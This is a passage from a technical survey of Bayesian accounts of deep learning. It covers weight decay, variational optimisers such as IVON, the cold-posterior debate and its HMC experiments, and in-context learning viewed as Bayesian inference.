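The theory was less successful at setting the strength of the decay. If the drift runs for long enough, $w^*$ follows a Gaussian with some variance $s^2$, so the Gaussian prior is still present but now acts at every step. The decay is then $\rho=\eta^2/(2s^2)$. In the experiments, $\eta$ and $s^2$ were both about 0.001, which gives a decay of about 0.0005 per step. Aitchison instead chose the decay freely and used 0.00005, a tenth of the derived value.

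The filtering account reproduced the form of AdamW but did not predict it, since AdamW already existed. It is still better evidence than most derivations of known algorithms, because one assumption about drift yields both AdamW's square root and its separate weight decay.

### How decay changes training

Other researchers were finding that decay helps even where a prior should have no effect. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each unit, so multiplying a normalised layer's weights by any positive number leaves the network's function unchanged. A Gaussian prior of any width gives every direction in weight space equal probability, so changing the width does not affect the posterior over functions. The posterior also has no peak, because shrinking the weights always raises the prior density without changing the fit. On the prior account, the strength of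 the decay on these layers should make no difference.

In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), weight decay raised the accuracy of a 32-layer residual network trained with SGD on CIFAR-100 from 73.6% to 77.7%. Nearly all of the gain came from decaying the normalised layers. Decaying the final layer, the only one without normalisation, had little effect.

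Their explanation was the effective learning rate. When only the direction of the weights matters, a step of a given length turns a long weight vector less than a short one. Long vectors also have smaller gradients, so the effective rate is proportional to $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$. Without decay, the weights grew and the effective rate fell tenfold over the first 50 passes through the data, whereas with decay it stayed roughly constant until the learning-rate schedule lowered $\eta$.

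To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a network without decay and, after each pass, rescaled each layer's weights to the length they had in a network with decay. The rescaling leaves predictions unchanged and affects only how far later steps change the weights' direction. It gave almost the entire benefit of decay, and adding ordinary decay to the final layer gave the rest. Their other two mechanisms apply to K-FAC, an optimiser that uses second derivatives.

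D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, tested the MAP reading more directly. They trained an 18-layer residual network with large and small initial learning rates, then lowered the rate in every run. Runs with the same weight decay ended with the same training loss and weight length, and therefore the same penalised loss, which is all that MAP estimation takes into account. Yet the runs that began with a large learning rate had the lowest test errors.

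D'Angelo and colleagues suggest that decay works together with gradient noise. On separable data, a classifier can keep reducing its loss by enlarging its weights, until the gradients and their noise almost vanish. Decay prevents this, and the remaining noise helps training find solutions that generalise better. In line with this, test error depended mainly on the product $\eta\lambda$, whose best value on a set of small ImageNet images was about 0.005. They offer the underlying theory as a conjecture.

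Language models have even less need for weight decay as a regulariser, because they train on most of their text only once. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and found almost no gap between training and test loss, even without decay. Yet decay strengths of 0.1 and 0.3 gave a lower final training loss than no decay. A penalty can't lower the minimum of the training loss, so the benefit must come from how training proceeds. The team then trained a model without decay on a learning-rate schedule that matched the effective rates of the runs with decay, and its loss followed the same curve.

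This worked only at full numerical precision. In bfloat16, a number format that saves time and memory, all three runs without decay diverged at a learning rate of 0.001 with longer inputs, while decay kept training stable. D'Angelo and colleagues also found that a plain penalty lowered the training loss as much as AdamW's direct decay. So the choice between them, which mattered a lot for image classifiers in 2017, may matter less for language models.

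Later work extended this explanation. In 2025 Jingyuan Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI reported that Muon, a newer optimiser, needed weight decay to work well at scale, because without it the weights and layer outputs grew beyond the range that bfloat16 represents precisely. Atli Kosson and colleagues found the same year that, for most of training, weight decay is what keeps the effect of each update similar across models of different widths. Researchers are still studying how weight decay affects stability, for example in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026).

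### Decay as a memory

If decay controls training, its best strength should depend on the training settings. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, made this precise by rewriting the AdamW update, with the tiny $\epsilon$ left out:

$$w_t=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_{t-1}+\eta\lambda\left(-\frac1\lambda\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}}\right).$$

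This is the formula for an exponential moving average. The weights are an average of past updates in which older updates count for less, and the average reaches back about

$$\tau=\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}$$

steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, $\tau$ is about 33,000 steps. An update from 33,000 steps ago counts about 37% as much as the latest one.

Wang and Aitchison argued that the average should cover at least roughly one full pass through the data, so that every example contributes. It should not be much longer than the whole run, or the weights would retain too much of their random starting values. The smaller Llama 1 models fit this well. They trained on 1 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million, or 250,000 steps. At the settings above, the timescale rose from 13% of the run at the start to 1.33 times the run at the end, as the learning rate fell by a factor of ten.

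The rule predicts that weight decay should fall as the dataset grows. Doubling the dataset at a fixed batch size doubles the steps in each pass, so $\lambda$ must be halved to keep the timescale at the same number of passes. Wang and Aitchison trained a residual network and a vision transformer on subsets of ImageNet ranging from 80,000 to 1.28 million small images. The best $\lambda$ fell sharply as the data grew, while the best timescale, measured in passes, stayed fairly stable.

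The Gaussian prior implies the same halving. Both accounts also imply that $\lambda$ should grow in proportion to width. For the prior, this follows from Neal's rule that the prior variance should be inversely proportional to width. For the timescale, it follows from keeping the timescale constant while lowering the learning rate in proportion to width, a common practice that Wang and Aitchison assume. The accounts disagree about batch size and learning rate. Neither appears in the prior, but both affect the timescale in passes, which is $B/(\eta\lambda n)$, where $B$ is the batch size.

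*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) tested these relationships on language models trained with 20 to 1,280 tokens per weight. For a model with 610 million weights, the best decay grew in proportion to batch size over a 32-fold range, as the timescale rule predicts. But the best timescale, as a fraction of the run, fell roughly as the number of tokens per weight to the power −0.52, instead of staying constant. With everything else fixed, the best decay therefore falls as about $D^{-0.48}$, where $D$ is the number of tokens.

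The table shows the factor by which each account would change $\lambda$. The last row assumes that doubling the width quadruples the number of weights.

| Change | Gaussian prior | Constant timescale | Bergsma and colleagues' law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the data | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| Twice the batch size | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Half the learning rate | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Twice the width, half the learning rate | 2 | 2 | about 1 |

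The prior gives the worst predictions here because it leaves out the effect of batch size. The constant timescale gets batch size right but overstates the effect of more data, at least when a model is trained on its text only once. A 2017 rule of thumb from Loshchilov and Hutter comes closer on that point. After a few experiments, they suggested that decay should fall with the square root of the number of steps, which gives a factor of 0.71 for twice the data.

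The timescale rule probably did not come from the filtering account, although Aitchison worked on both. Wang and Aitchison derive the rule by rearranging the AdamW update, without using a prior, a posterior or a drifting weight, and their paper does not cite the filtering paper. The ideas are related, because in the filter $1/\rho$ is also the number of steps over which old information fades. The earlier work may have helped Aitchison notice the average, but anyone could have found it by writing out the update.

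These laws have improved results only modestly. In Bergsma and colleagues' tests at the best batch size, tuning the decay brought no improvement over the default of 0.1. At a batch size 32 times as large, tuning lowered the loss from 2.923 to 2.891. They call 0.1 standard practice, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still gives it as the typical value for language models. Even when $\lambda$ is fixed, the timescale varies between models because developers change the learning rate, the batch size and the length of training.

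### Optimisers that keep a posterior

While one group of researchers was explaining decay without a prior, another was designing optimisers from Bayesian principles. Their starting point was the Bayesian learning rule, Khan and Rue's general update for variational inference. For a Gaussian $q$ with mean $\mu$ and precision $P$ (the inverse of the variance), the rule is

$$P\leftarrow(1-\beta)P+\beta\,\mathbb E_q[\text{curvature}],\qquad \mu\leftarrow\mu-\beta\,P^{-1}\,\mathbb E_q[\text{gradient}],$$

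where $\beta$ is a step size and both averages refer to the total loss including the prior's penalty. The precision is a running average of the curvature, and the mean takes small steps in directions where the precision is high.

Measuring the curvature was the main practical difficulty. In 2019 Kazuki Osawa and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet with a method of this kind, but it needed the squared gradient of every single example and took about twice as long as Adam. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, removed that cost with IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). At each step IVON does the following:

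1. It draws weights $w$ from the Gaussian $q$, which has a separate mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ for each weight, and computes the gradient $g$ at $w$.
2. It estimates the curvature as $g\,(w-\mu)/\sigma^2$. If the gradient tends to rise as $w$ moves above $\mu$, the loss curves upwards and the estimate is positive on average.
3. It adds these noisy estimates to a running average $h$, with a correction that keeps the variance positive.
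4. It updates the mean and the variance:

$$\mu\leftarrow\mu-\eta\,\frac{\bar g+\delta\mu}{h+\delta},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{n(h+\delta)},$$

where $\bar g$ is a running average of gradients and $\delta$ is the decay strength. The variance shrinks as the dataset grows, which the dropout distribution at a fixed rate fails to do. The decay term $\delta\mu$ sits inside the fraction, so IVON rescales it along with the gradient, as a Gaussian prior requires. This is the arrangement that Loshchilov and Hutter had removed from Adam, although IVON divides by the curvature and not by a root of squared gradients. Like AdamW's users, Shen and colleagues treat the decay strength as a setting to tune.

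IVON usually needs only one random draw per step, so training takes almost the same time as with AdamW. In GPT-2 models trained from scratch on about 50 billion tokens, IVON reached a perplexity of 12.6 on held-out text with 773 million weights, compared with 13.0 for AdamW. Its perplexity was also 0.4 lower than AdamW's at 355 million weights, and 0.2 lower at 125 million.

On ImageNet they trained ResNet-50. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

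| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 0.066 |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.038 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 77.3% | 0.035 |
| IVON, average of 64 draws | 77.5% | 0.022 |

SGD is the fairer baseline, because AdamW is relatively weak on networks of this type. IVON achieves most of its accuracy gain over SGD with the mean weights alone, so that gain comes from how it trains. Averaging over the posterior adds little accuracy but accounts for most of the improvement in calibration, and it requires 64 forward passes per prediction. The comparison doesn't show whether the training benefit comes from having a posterior or just from adding noise to the weights and using a curvature estimate.

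By contrast, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) was designed without the Bayesian interpretation it later received. Pierre Foret and colleagues proposed it in 2020 to find flat minima. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Variational learning also uses the loss around the current weights, but it takes the average instead of the worst case. In *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes* (2022), Thomas Möllenhoff and Khan showed that replacing this average in the variational objective with a particular bound gives SAM's objective. They used the connection to derive a variant of SAM that resembles Adam and also estimates uncertainty.

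The best-known published recipes for large language models use neither IVON nor SAM. Llama 1 and 2, Stable LM and DeepSeek-V3 (2024) were trained with AdamW and a weight decay of 0.1, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2 (2025) with a version of Muon and the same decay. SAM needs two gradient computations per step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. IVON avoids this extra computation, but Shen and colleagues tested it on less than 1/300 of the text used for Kimi K2, which has about 1 trillion weights and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens.

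## From 2020: comparing the methods with the posterior itself

The usual Bayesian explanation of why dropout, gradient noise and ensembles work is that each approximates the posterior. If so, a method that approximates the posterior more closely should predict better, and the posterior itself should predict best. Until 2020 hardly anyone could check this on a realistic network, because sampling accurately from the posterior took too much computation.

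The prediction depends on whether the prior and the likelihood describe how the data arose. If they do, averaging over the posterior is the best way to predict, but otherwise the exact posterior can predict worse than a crude approximation. A bad result for the exact posterior would therefore not refute Bayes' rule, but closeness to the posterior could no longer explain a method's success.

### Cold posteriors

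In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) used Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to gradient steps, to sample 27 versions of ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights. Averaging the 27 networks' predictions gave 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, worse than the 92.2% from a single network trained with ordinary SGD.

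They then sampled from a modified posterior. Define the energy $U$ of a weight setting, and divide it by a temperature $T$:

$$U(w)=-\log p(D\mid w)-\log p(w),\qquad p_T(w\mid D)\propto e^{-U(w)/T}.$$

This distribution, the tempered posterior, equals the Bayes posterior at $T=1$ and narrows to the MAP estimate as $T$ falls towards zero. At $T=0.1$, two settings with posterior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have probabilities of about 0.98 and 0.02, as if every training example were counted ten times and the prior raised to the tenth power. Melis and colleagues tuned a different temperature, which acts on a classifier's scores and not on its weights.

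A tempered posterior with $T$ below 1 is called a cold posterior, and in theory it should do worse than the Bayes posterior. Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy and the predicted probabilities both improved a lot below $T=0.1$. Even at $T=0.0001$, the average of the samples beat both the Bayes posterior and the single SGD network. A second network, which classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

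Other researchers had been using cold posteriors for years. Wenzel and colleagues list four sampling papers that did so, one of them unknowingly, because of a programming mistake. Researchers using variational methods often did the equivalent by shrinking the KL term; Kingma and colleagues, for example, divided it by 3. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at $T=1$.

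They tested several possible causes:

- The sampler might be inaccurate. But on small networks with artificial data drawn from the model itself, it agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), and both did best at $T=1$, as the theory requires.
- Noise from small batches might distort the samples. But temperatures below 1 won at every batch size they tried.
- There might be too few samples. They estimated that an infinite number would lower the test loss at $T=1$ from 0.358 to 0.341, which was still worse than the cold posteriors.
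- The prior might be bad. Networks drawn from it put nearly all the training images into the same few classes, which is not something anyone believes about photographs. But making the Gaussian wider or narrower didn't remove the effect.

They suspected the prior most, and asked why anyone should want more accurate approximations to a posterior that predicts badly.

### The HMC study

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, argued the opposite, using much better samples. They ran full HMC on nearly the same two networks, using 512 Google TPU chips. On CIFAR-10, they kept 720 samples, each of which took about 70,000 gradient computations over the whole training set, or roughly an hour. The whole run used as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training, compared with 500 passes for one SGD network.

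They trained every method on 40,960 images without the usual data augmentation, which adds randomly flipped and shifted copies of the images, so all the scores are lower than those of Wenzel and colleagues. In the table, agreement is the share of ordinary test images on which a method and HMC choose the same class. For HMC itself, it is the agreement between one run and the other two. The last column gives accuracy on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

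| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| Langevin with momentum and a cyclical step size | 89.6% | 92.7% | 76.4% |
| Plain Langevin | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Wenzel and colleagues' sampler | 87.5% | 91.0% | 73.4% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
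| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |

On ordinary images the posterior did very well at $T=1$, and the methods that matched it more closely were also more accurate. The Bayesian account predicts this, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because HMC is right about 90% of the time, so any method that becomes more accurate, for any reason, will tend to agree with it more often. HMC was also only about one percentage point more accurate than the ensemble, though it used more than 2,000 times the computation.

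The ensemble matched HMC better than variational inference did. Its class probabilities were also closer to HMC's, at an average distance of 0.115, compared with 0.136 for variational inference. Plain Langevin was slightly closer, at 0.110. These figures support Wilson and Izmailov's claim that ensembles are at least as Bayesian as some methods that are called Bayesian. The study didn't include MC dropout.

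The study by Izmailov and colleagues did weaken one argument for ensembles, that a method has to start from several places to find different functions. With the same total computation, two or three HMC runs did only slightly better than one long run. A single run is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, so the posterior must contain connected regions in which the network's predictions vary widely.

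Ensembles and variational inference were slightly better calibrated than HMC, even though HMC matched the posterior most closely. All three were far better calibrated than the single network.

### Corrupted images

The results in the last column of the table go against the Bayesian account. HMC did no better than a single SGD network on corrupted images, and at high levels of corruption it did worse. Plain Langevin was the most accurate method, though it matched HMC less well than the sampler listed above it. Ensembles were known for doing well on shifted data of this kind, but closeness to the posterior can't explain this, because the posterior itself does badly there. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that a Bayesian method's good performance on corrupted data "may be a sign of *poor* posterior approximation".

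They reproduced the problem with a small network on MNIST digits. With heavy noise added to the test images, the SGD network classified nearly 60% of them correctly, and a single HMC sample about 20%. Each HMC sample fits the training data less well than an SGD solution. Averaging the samples makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. At a temperature of 0.001, HMC did about as well as SGD.

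Later in 2021 Pavel Izmailov and three colleagues published a fuller explanation. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, so the training data don't constrain the weights attached to them. The posterior for those weights is therefore the same as the prior, and every sample gives them random values. When noise lights up a corner, these weights feed random signals into the network. MAP training avoids this because weight decay shrinks such weights to zero, which is the benefit Krogh and Hertz described in 1991. From this explanation the group derived new priors that keep weights small along directions in which the training inputs don't vary, and these priors made the networks more robust to several kinds of corruption. The failed prediction did therefore lead to a derived technique, though one for people who already use Bayesian networks.

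### A competition to match the posterior

With the HMC samples, researchers could also score methods solely on how close they came to the posterior. Wilson, Izmailov and others ran such a competition at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. Entrants submitted predictions, and the organisers ranked them by how well they matched HMC's predictions, whether or not HMC's were correct.

Thomas Möllenhoff, Khan and colleagues won a first prize in the competition with an early version of IVON, the variational optimiser that their group later tested on GPT-2. The competition may have helped to develop a useful optimiser, but its scores can't show that matching the posterior is worth the effort. IVON later outperformed AdamW in tests that did not measure closeness to a posterior.

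### Why lower temperatures help

Izmailov and colleagues found no need for cold posteriors. On the film reviews, $T=1$ gave the best accuracy of the temperatures they tried. They reran the earlier code with and without data augmentation to find out why Wenzel and colleagues had seen the opposite on CIFAR-10.

| Network and training data | Accuracy at $T=1$ | Accuracy at $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, augmented | 87.5% | 91.1% |
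| Filter response normalisation, augmented | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch normalisation, not augmented | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response normalisation, not augmented | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling the posterior helped only with data augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar test, and without augmentation the cold posterior's advantage had shrunk to 0.7 percentage points (87.8% against 87.1%). They had discounted augmentation as the main cause because their film-review network, which used none, also did better when cold. But when Izmailov and colleagues ran the code for that network with its default settings, the network did much better at $T=1$ than the original paper had reported.

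This only partly defends the Bayes posterior, because practitioners want to use data augmentation. The best score in the table is for a cold posterior with augmented data.

*How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann, 2022) explains why tempering and data augmentation go together. Flipped and shifted copies of a photograph give the network more information than the original alone, but less than the same number of new photographs would. The paper proves in simplified settings that the temperature corrects the effective number of examples. If the copies of each photograph together carry as much information as five independent photographs, $T$ should be about 1/5. The right value depends on how similar the copies are and how far the network already ignores such changes.

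Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, had proposed a different cause, the way people build datasets. Suppose $S$ people label each image and the curators keep it only if they all agree. The probability of a label is then the probability that all $S$ people chose it:

$$p(y\mid x,w)^S.$$

If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and three people agree on that label, the likelihood is $0.8^3\approx0.51$. Agreement among $S$ people raises the likelihood to the power $S$, which has the same effect as a temperature of $1/S$ on the likelihood, so a cold posterior may be close to the correct posterior for curated data.

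This account made new predictions, and Aitchison tested three of them:

1. Cooling should help more on curated data. Aitchison compared galaxy images on which about 50 volunteers had mostly agreed with images picked at random. Cooling cut the test error by a factor of about three on the first set, but changed it by only about 20% on the second.
2. Cooling should be unnecessary if the network sees every label. Training on about 50 labels per CIFAR-10 image removed most of the effect. But 50 labels make the likelihood 50 times as strong, which is nearly the same thing as cooling, as Aitchison acknowledged.
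3. Random errors in the labels should remove the effect. They did, and with enough errors it reversed.

The galaxy result is the most convincing, though some of the effect remained in the random set, possibly because Aitchison augmented both sets of images with rotations. Aitchison still advised caution about cooling because a network that needs a lot of it may have a bad prior or an inaccurate sampler.

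In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) tested three rival explanations for the cold posterior effect. They found no effect in a real curated dataset, but they could create one by curating data artificially and strictly enough. Augmentation was sufficient to produce the effect but not necessary. To test the prior, they varied the size of the training set. A prior matters most when data are scarce, whereas curation should have the same effect at any size. The results linked the cold posterior effect strongly to the prior. Because each of the three causes could produce it alone, they did not expect a simple fix.

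The evidence on priors is mixed. In the HMC study, three shapes of prior gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9% on the film reviews, and every prior width tested on either dataset beat SGD. Vincent Fortuin and colleagues reported in 2021 that priors allowing more very large weights could remove the cold posterior effect in convolutional networks, but Noci and colleagues describe the performance gains there as less striking.

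### What people could do with the explanations

According to several of these accounts, the standard model overestimates the noise in labels. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argued that common priors build in this mistake, and that it matters most on benchmarks like CIFAR-10, whose labels are very reliable. They also showed that for Gaussian process regression, a posterior at any temperature is the exact posterior for some other prior. That isn't true for classifiers, so they could defend cooling only as a rough way to express what people believe about the labels.

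In 2022, Sanyam Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a usable change to the likelihood. A standard classifier has no setting for label noise, and they showed that augmentation makes its likelihood even softer. They replaced it with a likelihood that has an explicit noise setting, built from a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over class probabilities). At $T=1$, the new likelihood matched or beat the cold posteriors. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) corrects the prior instead, favouring networks that make confident predictions, and nearly matches the performance of a cold posterior.

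The explanations based on augmentation and curation mainly gave people a reason to keep tuning the temperature. Kapoor and colleagues offered a replacement for the temperature, but it too has a setting that someone must choose. Neither the replacement nor the confident prior has become a routine part of training outside Bayesian deep learning.

### The 2026 case for sampling

Sommer and Rügamer think the argument over cold posteriors is largely settled. They attribute much of the effect to augmentation and the choice of likelihood, not to a flaw in the posterior, and argue that the field should now make a serious effort to sample from it. They point out that sampling takes less computation when it starts from an already trained network, and they cite results from three recent papers. The first of these is Sommer's own and supplies the first two networks in the table.

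| Network | Weights sampled | Measure | Baseline | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Accuracy | 90% (ensemble) | 91% |
| | | Average log probability | −0.30 (ensemble) | −0.26 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Accuracy | 77% (ensemble) | 77% |
| | | Average log probability | −0.99 (ensemble) | −0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Average log probability | −0.56 (weight averaging) | −0.31 |
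| | | Calibration error | 0.014 (weight averaging) | 0.005 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 218 million of 8 billion | Detecting unfamiliar inputs (1 is perfect) | 0.80 (SGD) | 0.95 |
| | | Loss on English text (lower is better) | 4.20 (SGD) | 4.40 |

Sampling improved the probabilities and calibration of the image classifiers more than their accuracy. It was less clearly successful for the language model, because it made the model's predictions of English text worse. The language model's baseline was also a single fine-tuned model rather than an ensemble, so any kind of averaging might have produced the improvement in detecting unfamiliar inputs.

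These scores are also weaker evidence about the exact posterior than the HMC study's results. Sommer and Rügamer accept that nobody can guarantee that a sampler has converged on a network of this size, and they call sampling an approximate method too. A sampler that starts from a trained network and explores nearby may do well partly because, unlike full HMC at $T=1$, it stays close to good solutions.

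They write that the adoption of sampling "remains limited" and that the promise of principled uncertainty estimates for neural networks is "long-standing yet unfulfilled". They see the computation needed for predictions as the main remaining obstacle. Every stored sample has to process every new input, so a prediction can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with one network. They propose compressing the samples into a smaller set, but leave this for future work.

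Full HMC has served as the reference only for networks with at most a few million weights. The samplers in the table that need less computation handle tens of millions of weights, plus a small part of one language model. Sommer and Rügamer say that sampling billions of weights is infeasible for most practitioners, and that the benefits for open-ended text generation are still unclear. They expect more benefit from language models used as classifiers, for example in medical triage, where the uncertainty is about which answer is right.

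## From 2021: in-context learning as Bayesian inference

The Bayesian interpretations of dropout, gradient noise and ensembles concern a posterior over a network's weights. In in-context learning, the weights stay fixed and the model picks up the task from solved examples in its prompt. Xie, Liang and colleagues illustrate this in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) with a prompt that gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi, then starts a sentence about Marie Curie. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, continues the sentence with "Polish".

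OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next word of ordinary text, which rarely lists the nationalities of unrelated people. Nobody had designed the model to learn from examples, so its ability to do so needed an explanation. It was also puzzling that, in practice, accuracy depended heavily on which examples a prompt contained, and even on their order.

### Inferring the task

Xie and colleagues start from the fact that documents are coherent. A short biography usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model that predicts its words well has to work out early what kind of document it is. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property the concept. The examples in a prompt also share a concept, and they argue that the model infers it the same way. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them with the first Bayesian account of in-context learning.

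The prediction is an average over concepts $c$:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{c}p(\text{output}\mid c,\text{prompt})\;p(c\mid\text{prompt}).$$

This is the posterior predictive with concepts, or tasks, in place of weight settings. The prior reflects how common each concept was in the training text.

Suppose the user's intended task has a prior probability of 0.1 and gives each example in the prompt a probability of 0.8. A rival task has a prior probability of 0.9 but gives each example a probability of only 0.5. Each example multiplies the odds of the intended task by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The odds start at 1 to 9, so after $n$ examples they are $1.6^n/9$.

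| Examples seen | Probability of the intended task | Probability given to the next example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

The intended task becomes the more likely one at the fifth example.

Real prompts complicate this because they join separate examples in ways ordinary text rarely does. A prompt might jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", whereas in a biography "German" might lead to an occupation but hardly ever to that name. These jumps can mislead the inference. Xie and colleagues proved that, given enough examples, the model still makes the best prediction if each example gives more information about the concept than the jumps can obscure. The proof assumes that the prompt's concept occurs in the training text and that the model has learned the distribution of that text perfectly. It also assumes that each concept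 produces text through a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that moves between unobserved states and emits a word from each.

They tested the idea on about 10 million words of artificial text generated from five concepts. Both transformers and LSTMs trained on this text learned in context, and did better with more examples and longer ones. The ability disappeared when the training text had only one concept, when its word transitions were random, or when the prompts used concepts absent from training.

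However, a model's fit to the training text did not determine how well it learned in context. A 16-layer transformer had a loss of 1.33 on held-out text and an in-context accuracy of 85%. An LSTM with a quarter as many weights had a slightly worse loss, 1.35, but an accuracy of 96%. The theorem assumes a perfect fit, so it can't explain such differences between imperfect models.

### Three different claims

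The claim that in-context learning is Bayesian may be about an ideal learner, a trained model's behaviour, or that model's internal mechanism.

The claim about an ideal learner is a mathematical result, which *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states for a model with unlimited capacity and training data. A model's average log loss is lowest when its probabilities equal the true conditional probabilities, and for text drawn from a mixture of tasks, those are the posterior predictive probabilities. Prior-data fitted networks, which researchers train on tasks drawn from a prior they choose, use the same result. No experiment on a transformer could refute it, but it doesn't show what a finite network learns.

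The behavioural claim is that a trained model's predictions match those of a Bayesian with some stated prior. Researchers can test this without looking inside the network. Xie and colleagues' experiment tested it only partly, because it measured accuracy instead of comparing the models' probabilities with exact posterior probabilities. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) warns that a good average loss is not enough to establish Bayesian behaviour.

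The mechanistic claim is that the network represents a posterior over tasks and updates it as it reads the prompt. Predictions that match Bayesian inference can't establish this, since different computations can produce the same predictions. Transformers can also learn from a prompt by computing something like steps of gradient descent on its examples.

### Varying the number of training tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested the behavioural claim in a setting where they could calculate the right answers exactly. Each task was a linear function of eight inputs, with coefficients drawn from a standard Gaussian. Each prompt contained up to 16 noisy input–output pairs from one function. They trained transformers on a fixed set of $M$ functions and varied $M$ from a few to about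 a million.

They compared each transformer with two Bayesian predictors that have different priors. One has a prior on the $M$ training functions only, and predicts with a weighted average of them:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad \pi_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\!\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

This predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. The other predictor has a Gaussian prior on all linear functions, which makes it ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay). The noise variance was 0.25 and the coefficient variance was 1, so the best decay strength is 0.25, the value given by Krogh and Hertz's 1991 formula.

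With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer matched the predictor whose prior contains only those functions, and did badly on new ones. With more functions, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, training on more data per function brought the transformer closer to the predictor with the training-set prior. Above it, more data brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, even though this meant a higher loss on the training tasks than it could have achieved.

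Raventós and colleagues checked some simpler explanations. Training a smaller transformer four times as long did not change its threshold. The transformer might also have memorised the training functions only approximately, so they replaced each function in the prior with a Gaussian centred on it, using the best possible width. The transformer still did better on new functions than predictions based on this prior. More weight decay lowered the threshold, which suggests that regularisation helps a network generalise beyond its training tasks.

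They concluded that Bayesian inference on the training distribution cannot fully explain in-context learning, which counts against extending the ideal-learner result to real networks. But the transformer behaved like ridge regression, which is also Bayesian but uses a prior that covers functions the transformer had never seen. The theory did not explain where that prior came from.

### Memorising and generalising

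Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed an answer by applying Bayes' rule a second time. They call the predictor with the training-set prior "memorizing" and the one with the broader prior "generalizing", and treat training itself as weighing evidence between the two. After $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks, the log odds are

$$\log\frac{p(\text{memorising})}{p(\text{generalising})}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

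$\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. $\Delta K^\beta$ is a penalty for its greater complexity, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The network's prediction should be an average of the two predictors' outputs, weighted by these odds. Early in training the complexity penalty dominates, so the network generalises. Evidence for memorising builds up as training continues. With more tasks, the memorising predictor is more complex and its loss advantage is smaller, so memorisation takes longer.

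The formula has three free parameters, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them on some combinations of $N$ and $D$, and the formula then predicted the transformers' outputs on others. They did this for linear regression, classification and guessing the next ball drawn from an urn. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the regression outputs, and the rank correlation for the urn task was 0.97.

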